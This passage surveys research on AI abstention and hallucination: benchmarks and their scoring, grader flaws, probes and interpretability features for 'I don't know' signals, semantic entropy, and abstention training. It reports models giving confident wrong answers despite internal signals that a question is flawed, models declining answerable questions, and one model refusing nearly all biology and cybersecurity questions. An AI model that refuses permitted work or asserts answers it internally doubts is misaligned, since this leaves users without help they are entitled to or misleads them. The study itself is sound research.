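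The questions meant to test for outdated knowledge are also out of date. The researchers compared versions of a current-affairs dataset from October and December 2024 and labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed in between. A model trained in 2026 can learn those answers from its training data. Even the original models could have achieved a perfect score only by luck, because a model trained before October 2024 can't tell which answers changed later. If it declines every question about current affairs, it also declines those whose answers stayed the same.

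### Questions a model may not know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested models on questions that do have answers. Their test, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. One asks which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. The models cannot search the web, and the instructions tell them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

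Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses with these grades, then

$$\text{score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The score subtracts one point for an error and gives nothing for abstaining. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%, by the formula in the section on why language models answer when they do not know.

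In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest and Grok 4 to 64%.

Scores rose quickly over the following year. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 42 for that Google model and 43 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and 7.5% incorrectly, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and about 19% incorrectly. Their hallucination rates, meaning the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, were 15% and 51%.

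If partially correct responses count as abstentions, Argon answered 57.5% of the questions (its coverage), and 13% of those answers were wrong (its selective risk). GPT-6 Astra's coverage was 82% and its selective risk was 23%.

Per 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra gave about 24 more answers than Argon, 13 of them right and 11 wrong, so a penalty of one point per error leaves the models almost level. With a penalty of three points, Argon would score about 27 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. Someone who can easily check the answers, such as a quiz writer with a reference library, may still prefer GPT-6 Astra because it gives more of them.

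### Version 1.1

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with a revised version, 1.1. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the new set as private, with 3,000 questions that each model answers once. The table combines version 1.1 results from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and its leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The shares of wrong answers, the coverage and the selective risk are calculated from the published figures, as are the accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.1. Partially correct responses again count as abstentions.

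| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 63% | 7% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 83% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 90% | 24% | 46 |

Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 have the same score, although Fable gave about ten times as many wrong answers. A single score that combines knowledge and caution can't show this difference. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models, and gives accuracy twice the weight.

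The October figures also suggest that a high hallucination rate is not simply a sign of a weak model. Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 59, 58 and 57 points in the overall ranking, but Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, while the other two had rates of 50%. How often a model declines a factual question therefore seems to depend largely on how its developer trained it. Jackson and colleagues had already found that, among models whose weights are public, larger ones had more factual knowledge but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

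Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra in October. In the same comparison, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra.

A higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean more wrong answers, because the rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. For example, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 50% is wrong on 20% of all questions, while a successor that answers 70% correctly and has a rate of 60% is wrong on 18%.

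A low rate alone proves little, since a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The model is too small to store many facts, and it presumably declined to answer nearly every question.

### Why did Argon's rate fall?

Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original questions, or about 450 wrong answers out of the 3,000 questions it did not get right. On version 1.1, the rate was 4%, or about 62 out of 1,560. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

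Artificial Analysis made several changes to the test but did not link any of them to Argon's result. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors. Removing easy questions can't explain the fall in Argon's hallucination rate, because the rate excludes questions that Argon answers correctly.

Correcting faulty questions is a more promising explanation for the fall in Argon's wrong answers from 7.5% to about 2% of all responses. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong. A cautious model makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions can account for most of its recorded errors. This explanation would require roughly one in twenty of the original questions to have been faulty.

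But then correcting faulty questions should have helped GPT-6 Astra too. If five of its 19 wrong answers per 100 questions had been due to such faults, its hallucination rate would have fallen from 51% to about 43%. Instead, it fell only to 50%. GPT-6 Astra may have guessed more often on the new questions, which would have hidden the improvement. Google may also have changed Argon, which was available only to selected users when the September results came out. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

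### Invented concepts

Questions about things that don't exist need no answer key. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 nonexistent concepts by recombining parts of real ones. For example, they joined pieces of "enteric" and "macromolecule" to make "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". For names of events and works, they attached a distinctive phrase to a common pattern, which produced a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human".

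They then searched a collection of 3.4 billion documents and discarded every concept that appeared in it. This again relies on the closed-world assumption, treating a concept as non-existent if the collection doesn't mention it. The assumption is probably safe for "entermolecule chemistry", but a "Dock Hill miners' strike", another item on the list, could have happened without appearing in the collection.

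Six small models answered questions about the whole set. They treated the invented concepts as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, because the second question presupposes that there is something to explain. Results also varied by model, with Gemma 3 12B treating the concepts as real in 73.3% of its responses, compared with 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Jung and Gonen call these figures hallucination rates, but they are shares of all responses and so can't be compared with those of AA-Omniscience.

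The tests covered 23 models, some only on parts of the set. Larger models, reasoning models and models specialized in medicine or law often abstained no more than small general-purpose ones.

Jung and Gonen test models on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, because models behave similarly towards real but rare ones, like an obscure disease, which are hard to collect in large numbers. They also found that models which often declined questions about invented concepts tended to decline questions about real ones relatively often. A good result on invented concepts may therefore reflect general caution as much as an ability to tell the known from the unknown.

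### Judges and answer keys

Researchers usually use another language model to grade free-form responses when there are tens of thousands of them. AbstentionBench used Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues also report that 86% of the responses it labelled as abstentions were labelled correctly, and that it identified 83% of all abstentions. Together, these figures imply that it mislabelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions. If the same error rates applied everywhere, a model that abstained on 70% of unanswerable questions would be scored as abstaining on only 61%.

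They can't apply to every dataset, though, because then no model could have scored below 9%, and some scored nearly zero on MediQ. The judge's reliability evidently varies between datasets, so small differences in the averages, such as the two points between the smallest and largest Llama models, mean little. The drop of 20 to 28 points after reasoning training is much harder to attribute to the judge's errors.

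Another, stranger flaw is that the judge's instructions include the label stating whether the model should have abstained, along with a warning that the label may be wrong. A judge that relied on the label would tend to see abstentions where they were appropriate and miss them where they were not. The results would then overstate how well models decline bad questions and understate how often they abstain needlessly.

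Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed most closely with human graders. Its grading instructions are not entirely consistent, since "100.2 million" counts as correct when the official answer is "100 million", but "28.1 million" counts as only partially correct when it is 28.

Small grading errors matter most for the most cautious models. On version 1.1, Argon gave about 1,440 right answers and 62 wrong ones. If the grader wrongly rejected 1% of Argon's right answers, those rejections would make up nearly a quarter of its recorded errors. The same rate of grading error would account for only about 3% of Claude Fable 5.1's roughly 660 wrong answers.

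An agent based on GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the original set of questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour models from the same family.

### Clues that give the answer away

A test overstates a model's ability if unanswerable questions differ from answerable ones in some superficial way. One part of AbstentionBench uses school mathematics problems with everything before the final question deleted. A problem such as "A baker makes 40 rolls and sells 25. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?"

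A program could score well on these problems by abstaining whenever one contains no numbers. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of them, compared with 53% of graduate-level science questions shortened in the same way. A harder test would keep the baker's 40 rolls and delete only the number sold. The dataset Underspecified Math Word Problems, also part of AbstentionBench, contains problems that were altered to make them unanswerable instead of being cut down to the final question.

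The wording of an invented concept can also reveal that it is invented. Jung and Gonen's list includes "Ava Tropical depression" and "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", whose word order is suspicious. Two people who rated samples found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. A model could reject some of the names because they are awkwardly worded rather than because they are unfamiliar. Such clues should make the test easier, which makes Gemma's 73.3% look worse.

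The opposite error occurs when a question labelled unanswerable has an answer, so that a model would lose marks for answering it correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded one dataset of web searches after finding that many of its supposedly unanswerable questions made sense without the accompanying text.

Models can also learn the tests during training. The developers of the Tülu models trained them on a companion set to part of one AbstentionBench dataset, which contains similar questions. AbstentionBench is entirely public, so later models may have been trained on it. Artificial Analysis keeps its main question set private and publishes only a sample. When it launched version 1.1 of its test, the scores of 86 models on the private and public questions were almost perfectly correlated.

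### Abstaining too often

Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on most datasets, nearly all of a model's abstentions were on questions it was right not to answer. This proportion, called precision, depends heavily on how many unanswerable questions the test contains.

Suppose a model abstains on 70% of unanswerable questions and 3% of answerable ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, 96% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only 2% of the questions in everyday use are unanswerable, the figure drops to 32%, so about two out of three abstentions are on answerable questions. A benchmark can compare how well models abstain, but estimating how often an abstention is justified in practice requires a sample of real questions.

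AA-Omniscience counts a declined question as "not attempted" whether the model could not have answered it or was too cautious. On the original questions, Argon gave five percentage points fewer right answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an older model from the same company. Argon may know less, or it may decline questions it could answer correctly. Asking it each declined question again and requiring an answer could show which. If fewer than half of these forced answers were right, declining would have scored better on the test.

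A test's instructions also affect how often models abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found that adding instructions on when not to answer made models abstain more, with little loss of precision. The instructions in AA-Omniscience invite models to admit ignorance, but most chatbot users don't. Models are therefore probably more cautious on AA-Omniscience than in ordinary conversations, where they may guess more often.

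### Refusals on policy grounds

A model may also decline a question because its developer considers the topic dangerous. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded a set of safety-related requests from AbstentionBench for this reason. Their judge can still mistake a safety refusal for abstention, because it is instructed to count "I'm sorry but I cannot assist you with that" as a good response to a question with a false premise, even though the reply doesn't show that the model detected a problem with the question.

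AA-Omniscience likewise records every refusal as "not attempted". Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 virology questions right and 40 wrong, but a safety rule makes it refuse them all. The rule lowers its score on these questions from 20 to zero and its hallucination rate from 100% to zero. Someone looking only at the hallucination rate would conclude that the model had become much better at recognizing its limits.

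This confusion affects tests of current models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can take over such requests, so Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers, which covered about 8% of the tasks in its overall ranking, mostly science questions. The version 1.1 results for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also come from setups with a fallback, so some of the answers and abstentions may come from a different model.

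## Experiments on what models can tell about their own limits

When a model answers a question it should have declined, it may have had no internal signal distinguishing that question from ones it could answer, or it may have had a signal that didn't change its reply. In the second case, a designer could read the signal and act on it. Researchers have looked for such signals in models' internal activity, in the variation between repeated answers, and in the confidence models state when asked.

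### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. To build one, researchers give the model questions labelled, for example, as answerable or unanswerable, and record the activations. They then train the probe to tell the two groups apart, leaving the model unchanged.

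One of the simplest probes uses the difference between a model's average activations on unanswerable questions and on answerable ones. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (4, 1) on unanswerable questions and (1, 3) on answerable ones. The difference is (3, −2), so the probe scores a question by taking three times the first activation minus twice the second. The two averages score 10 and −3, and a cutoff halfway between these scores is 3.5. A new question with activations (3, 1) scores 7, so the probe labels it unanswerable.

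In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong, using ten datasets and four models with seven or eight billion parameters. On trivia questions, a probe that read Mistral-7b-instruct's activations at the end of the question, before the model wrote anything, achieved an AUROC of 76%. A probe that read them at the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, reached 85%. The best measure based on the model's scores for its output words reached 75%. Much of the information about whether the answer would be wrong was therefore available before the model answered.

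A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see if the reply changes.

### A default "can't answer" pathway

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how the features affect each other. One group of features, active by default, makes the model reply that it lacks the information. If a question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities switch this group off and the model answers. If the question is which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name, the group stays active and the model declines to answer.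 When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

The pathway can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the features for known entities, which suppressed the default. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model declined to answer.

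The pathway thus depends on the boundary assumption that a system familiar with a name can answer the question about it. The assumption holds for Michael Jordan's sport but not for Karpathy's papers. It resembles the false completeness statement about flights from Bergen, because in both cases the system has some facts about a subject and proceeds as if it had the fact it needs to answer the question.

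This account is incomplete. Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts. Some interventions also failed. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller public models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They looked for features that were active on many unknown entities and few known ones, or the reverse. The best of these distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was active on "Wilson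 Brown", an invented player, and on the altered film and song titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening this feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing it greatly reduced refusals. The feature came from the model before chat training, so chat training seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal. The feature also makes later parts of the model attend less to the entity's name, which interferes with recalling facts about the entity.

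The signal had less effect when Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and strengthening or weakening the features changed this only slightly. In another experiment, they excluded the questions the model declined and looked for features that predicted errors on the rest. The best feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 73%. That feature also responds to ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

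### Why a model may answer despite the signal

Nguyen and colleagues studied how the signal loses out in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_t$. The researchers took the highest score of any token that could start an answer (the set $\mathcal{C}$) and subtracted the highest score of any token that typically starts an abstention (the set $\mathcal{A}$):

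$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t\in\mathcal{C}} z_t(x) - \max_{t\in\mathcal{A}} z_t(x).$$

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 81%, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

The margin is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's components. If early components contribute +7 and late ones −4, the margin is +3 and the model answers, even though the late components pushed towards abstention. To find the components that matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and observed which gates resisted pressure to open or close. In the median model, about 5% of components drove the decision. Those that promote abstention tended to come later than those that promote answering, and were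 often too weak to outweigh them.

Amplifying the late components up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering from 29.6% to 19.7%. But the models also leaned towards declining more of the answerable questions (41.5%, up from 32.0%), so the change mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

A small classifier that took the contributions as separate inputs made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin did, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Adding the contributions together evidently discards useful information. Nguyen and colleagues describe unwarranted answers as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. This seems only partly right, because their classifier still got almost one decision in five wrong, and some of those errors may come from the signal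 itself.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Nguyen and colleagues did not study answerable questions that a model gets wrong. In the veterinary example, they would have covered the prednisone dose but not the kennel rota. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on both kinds of failure, using answerable and unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset.

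For each question, Wagner calculated the model's confidence in the words of its answer and a probe's score for answerability. The table gives the averages for Gemma 2 2B on a standardized scale.

| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Probe's answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

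Confidence was higher for right answers but nearly the same for wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions. The probe separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones, but among the answerable ones it gave nearly the same score to right and wrong answers. The other four models showed a similar pattern. This kind of confidence is a poor input for Chow's rule when a question has no answer.

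Using both scores can therefore preserve more right answers. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, Wagner limited how many unanswerable questions the system could answer and how many wrong answers it could give. With a cutoff on confidence alone, the system kept 5 of the 16 right answers. With a cutoff on each score, it kept 12, and with a trained combination of the two, it kept 13. These counts are too small to show which of the last two methods is better.

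The probes for answerability achieved AUROCs of 97% to 99%, but much of this came from the wording of the questions. A classifier based only on which words a question contained scored 87%, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than its answerable ones and cover different subjects. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The table shows the range of AUROCs over the five models.

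| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the model's confidence | 54–67% | 50–58% |
| Asking the model whether it can answer correctly | 61–88% | 54–66% |
| Classifier using only the question's words | 87% | 59% |
| Probe | 97–99% | 69–73% |

A probe based on the difference between averages scored slightly higher on CREPE, at 74% to 78%. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound scored 43% to 67%. The models' activations therefore contain more information about false premises than their answers show, but far less than the SelfAware results suggest.

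Wagner also told Llama 3.1 8B to point out any false premise instead of answering. Without this instruction, the model explicitly challenged none of the false premises. With it, the model challenged 74% of them but also 57% of sound questions, in one case by claiming that the antibiotic ointment Neosporin is not an antibiotic. When the model received the instruction only for questions the probe flagged, it challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions.

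If a quarter of questions have a false premise, as in CREPE, about 30% of the model's challenges would be justified when it always gets the instruction, compared with 50% when the probe decides whether to give it. A justified challenge can still contain a wrong correction. An automatic check confirmed the correction in only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises, though some of the rest may have been valid but worded differently.

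### Comparing several answers

Researchers can also look for uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times, which doesn't require access to its activations. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can judge.

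Suppose a model answers the question "When did the lighthouse open?" ten times. Six answers mean 1871, in wordings such as "It opened in 1871" and "The opening was in 1871". Three mean 1874 and one means 1880. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k\ln p_k = -(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90.$$

When ten answers are grouped by meaning, their entropy is zero if they all mean the same thing and about 2.30 if they all mean different things. Without the grouping, ten wordings of "1871" would look like ten different answers. A system can abstain when the entropy is above some cutoff.

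Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 79%. The same measure without grouping answers by meaning scored 69%, as did a probe trained on the models' activations. Grouping can fail, as when the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and so marked the model's correct date as uncertain.

The method also misses mistakes that the model repeats, a more serious limitation that it shares with conformal abstention. If the lighthouse opened in 1871 but all ten answers give 1874, the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help with systematic ones, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

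Semantic entropy also did badly on the unanswerable questions that Nguyen and colleagues used. Its average AUROC ranged from 42% to 60% across their ten models, close to chance. A model may give much the same reply every time when it accepts a false premise, and it can give varied replies to an answerable question.

Probes can in principle detect errors that a model repeats, but less reliably than other errors. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. Their probes had AUROCs of 84% to 90% for identifying questions with many different answers, but only 59% to 67% for identifying questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

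They also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers, picking the one it rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. In these cases, the activations contained information about the right answer that the model's usual choice did not reflect.

### Asking models how confident they are

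In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied two ways of asking a model to assess itself. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to one of its own answers being true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that it can answer a question correctly, which it can estimate before trying. According to Orgad and colleagues, the results show that models are relatively well calibrated when they evaluate their own answers.

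Later tests of whether models can pick out their own errors gave mixed results. Orgad and colleagues found that P(True) separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 66% for one model and 73% for another. Wagner used a version of P(IK), asking models whether they could answer a question correctly. This worked fairly well for two of the five models on SelfAware but poorly for all five on CREPE.

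ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 more capable models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions cover spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that someone could know only by having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model gave an answer together with a confidence from 0 to 100%, so the test doesn't show whether a model can predict failure before it tries.

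The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence $p_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.01. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence gives an average of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among the models, at 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367 and was often highly confident when wrong.

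The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good judgement about one's own answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a standard formula that separates the two:

$$B \approx \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability measures how far stated confidence departs from actual accuracy, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty equals $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is accuracy, which is the score a model would get if it gave every answer a confidence of $a$.

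Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so its uncertainty term was 0.143. Its score of 0.103 was lower, which means its confidence helped identify its errors. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 70.5% of the time and scored 0.105. The two scores were almost the same, but the volunteer's uncertainty term was higher, at 0.208. The volunteer's confidence was therefore considerably more informative than Gemini's, though this comparison rests on one person.

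Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models did not always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, did worse than Google's previous generation. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort, at 0.121. On the unknowable questions, the best models usually stated 25% confidence but were right more often, which suggests that some of the options were easier to guess than intended.

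Results are less encouraging on open-ended questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models from several families consistently stated high confidence in wrong answers to factual questions. When a model's answer was "I don't know", its stated confidence was almost always near zero, so the number added little information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compared stated confidence with probes in two families of reasoning models. The probes' probabilities closely matched actual accuracy and separated right from wrong reasoning better than the models' stated confidence, which was systematically too high.

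### Flaws that models can identify but do not mention

AbstentionBench showed that reasoning models sometimes express doubt while working on a problem and then give a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* studied this in mathematics problems that lacked necessary conditions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models could recognize the flaws but continually failed to abstain, which they describe as a mismatch between internal cognition and external response.

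Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie reported a similar gap for ambiguous questions in May 2026. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to *It noticed your question couldn't be answered. Then it answered* (2026), an online lesson about their study and related work. When asked whether a query was ambiguous, the models often recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. In normal use, the Claude models asked a clarifying question about 5% of the time, and most of the others almost never did. Giving the models retrieved documents made more queries answerable but clarifying questions even rarer.

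Part of this gap may come from how researchers measure recognition. The 60% to 80% figure covers only ambiguous queries, so a model that called every query ambiguous would score 100%. In Wagner's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B reported faults in most sound questions when the prompt told it to look for them. To show that a model can recognize ambiguity, a test must also measure how often the model calls clear queries ambiguous.

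Asking a model directly about ambiguity also changes the task. A model that can identify a missing detail when asked may not check for one while answering. Probes avoid this problem because they use activations from the ordinary task, and Nguyen and colleagues' results show that these activations contain some information about answerability.

### Do the signals carry over to new kinds of question?

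A probe would be most useful on questions its designers did not foresee. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most did better than chance, but they rarely beat a simple score based on the probabilities of the words in the answer. Some probes worked across tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers concluded that models have several separate signals of correctness, each tied to a type of skill.

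Training probes on more varied data may help. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that probes trained on many datasets generalized to new tasks and subjects, and treats this as evidence that models also have a shared representation of truthfulness. The two results are compatible, because a probe trained on a single dataset may learn patterns specific to that dataset even if a more general signal exists.

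The type of probe also affects how well it works on new datasets. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested whether two models' activations showed that a passage lacked the answer to a question. They calculated differences between the average activations for answerable and unanswerable questions, then chose the difference that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable" when added to its activations. On the dataset used to build them, trained classifiers caught about 87% of unanswerable questions and this simpler method caught about 83%. On other datasets, the classifiers' rate fell by an average of 30.2%, while the simpler method's fell by 7.4%.

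However, the best cutoff differed between datasets. Resetting it for each new dataset improved the results but required labelled examples from that dataset. A designer has no such examples when a new type of question appears, so the old cutoff may flag too many questions or too few, even if the probe still ranks them well.

Other tests also found partial transfer. Wagner's probes trained only on SelfAware scored 65% to 70% on CREPE, close to the 69% to 73% scored by probes trained on CREPE itself. On Gemma 2 2B, a SelfAware probe distinguished questions about real countries from questions about invented ones with an AUROC of 76%. On two new datasets, Nguyen and colleagues' classifier made better decisions than using the sign of the margin for all 12 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points.

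All of these tests used new questions that a researcher had chosen and labelled, so they can't show how a probe would behave on a type of question that nobody thought to include. A probe is a learned classifier, so it can fail on unfamiliar inputs in the same way as the models in earlier sections. In the example with two numbers, activations of (30, 10) score 70, far above the cutoff of 3.5. The probe would classify that question as unanswerable with more confidence than it had for any typical training example, even though no training example resembled it.

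A probe's failure on a new type of question is also hard to interpret. The model may have no information about its limits there, or it may have information in a form the probe did not learn to detect. Most probe evidence comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, since researchers need access to the activations. Wagner notes that much larger models may be better at assessing themselves.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, argue that designers can't anticipate all the ways users will ask flawed questions. Their method therefore sets its cutoff using only questions that have answers. They first compiled a list of 102 phrases that express doubt, such as "impossible to determine", by comparing reasoning on intact and deliberately damaged mathematics problems. They then recorded the highest density these phrases reached in the model's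 reasoning on each of a set of ordinary problems.

Conformal prediction turns these values into a cutoff. If the density on a new problem exceeds it, the system stops the model, which can then abstain or ask for clarification. Designers can choose the cutoff so that the system interrupts, for example, at most 5% of ordinary problems on average, as long as new ordinary problems are exchangeable with the original ones. The guarantee doesn't cover how many flawed questions the system will catch. If a model invents the missing information without expressing doubt, the density stays low and the system lets it answer.

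## Experiments on training models to abstain

Language models often answer a question even though their activations indicate that they shouldn't. Developers have tried to train them to decline such questions, first with examples and later with rewards.

### Learning from "I am unsure"

Ordinary fine-tuning can teach a model to guess. Examples containing facts that the model never learned in pretraining train it to give definite answers to questions it can't answer. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) changed the examples to prevent this. They asked the model every training question, then kept the correct answer in each example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They fine-tuned models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on these examples.

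Models trained to abstain declined 87% to 99% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions that were absent from training. The same models given ordinary fine-tuning instead declined only 1% to 35%, even though the prompt allowed them to refuse. However, a model that answered "unsure" to every question would have scored 100% on these sets.

A better test is whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The researchers measured this with average precision, which also rises with accuracy. On factual questions about subjects left out of training, the largest model scored 77% after abstention training, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning. The middle-sized model scored slightly lower after abstention training, at 75% compared with 78%.

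The labels also describe only the version of the model that produced them. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by scoring the model's current responses.

### A reward for declining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. By the threshold formula derived earlier, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

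Suppose a museum trains an assistant on five equally common kinds of question. The table shows the average reward for answering each kind.

| Kind of question | Chance of being right | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 | Penalty 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous painters | 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Painting techniques | 80% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Dates of minor works | 60% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 | −9.00 |
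| Former owners | 40% | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 | −14.00 |
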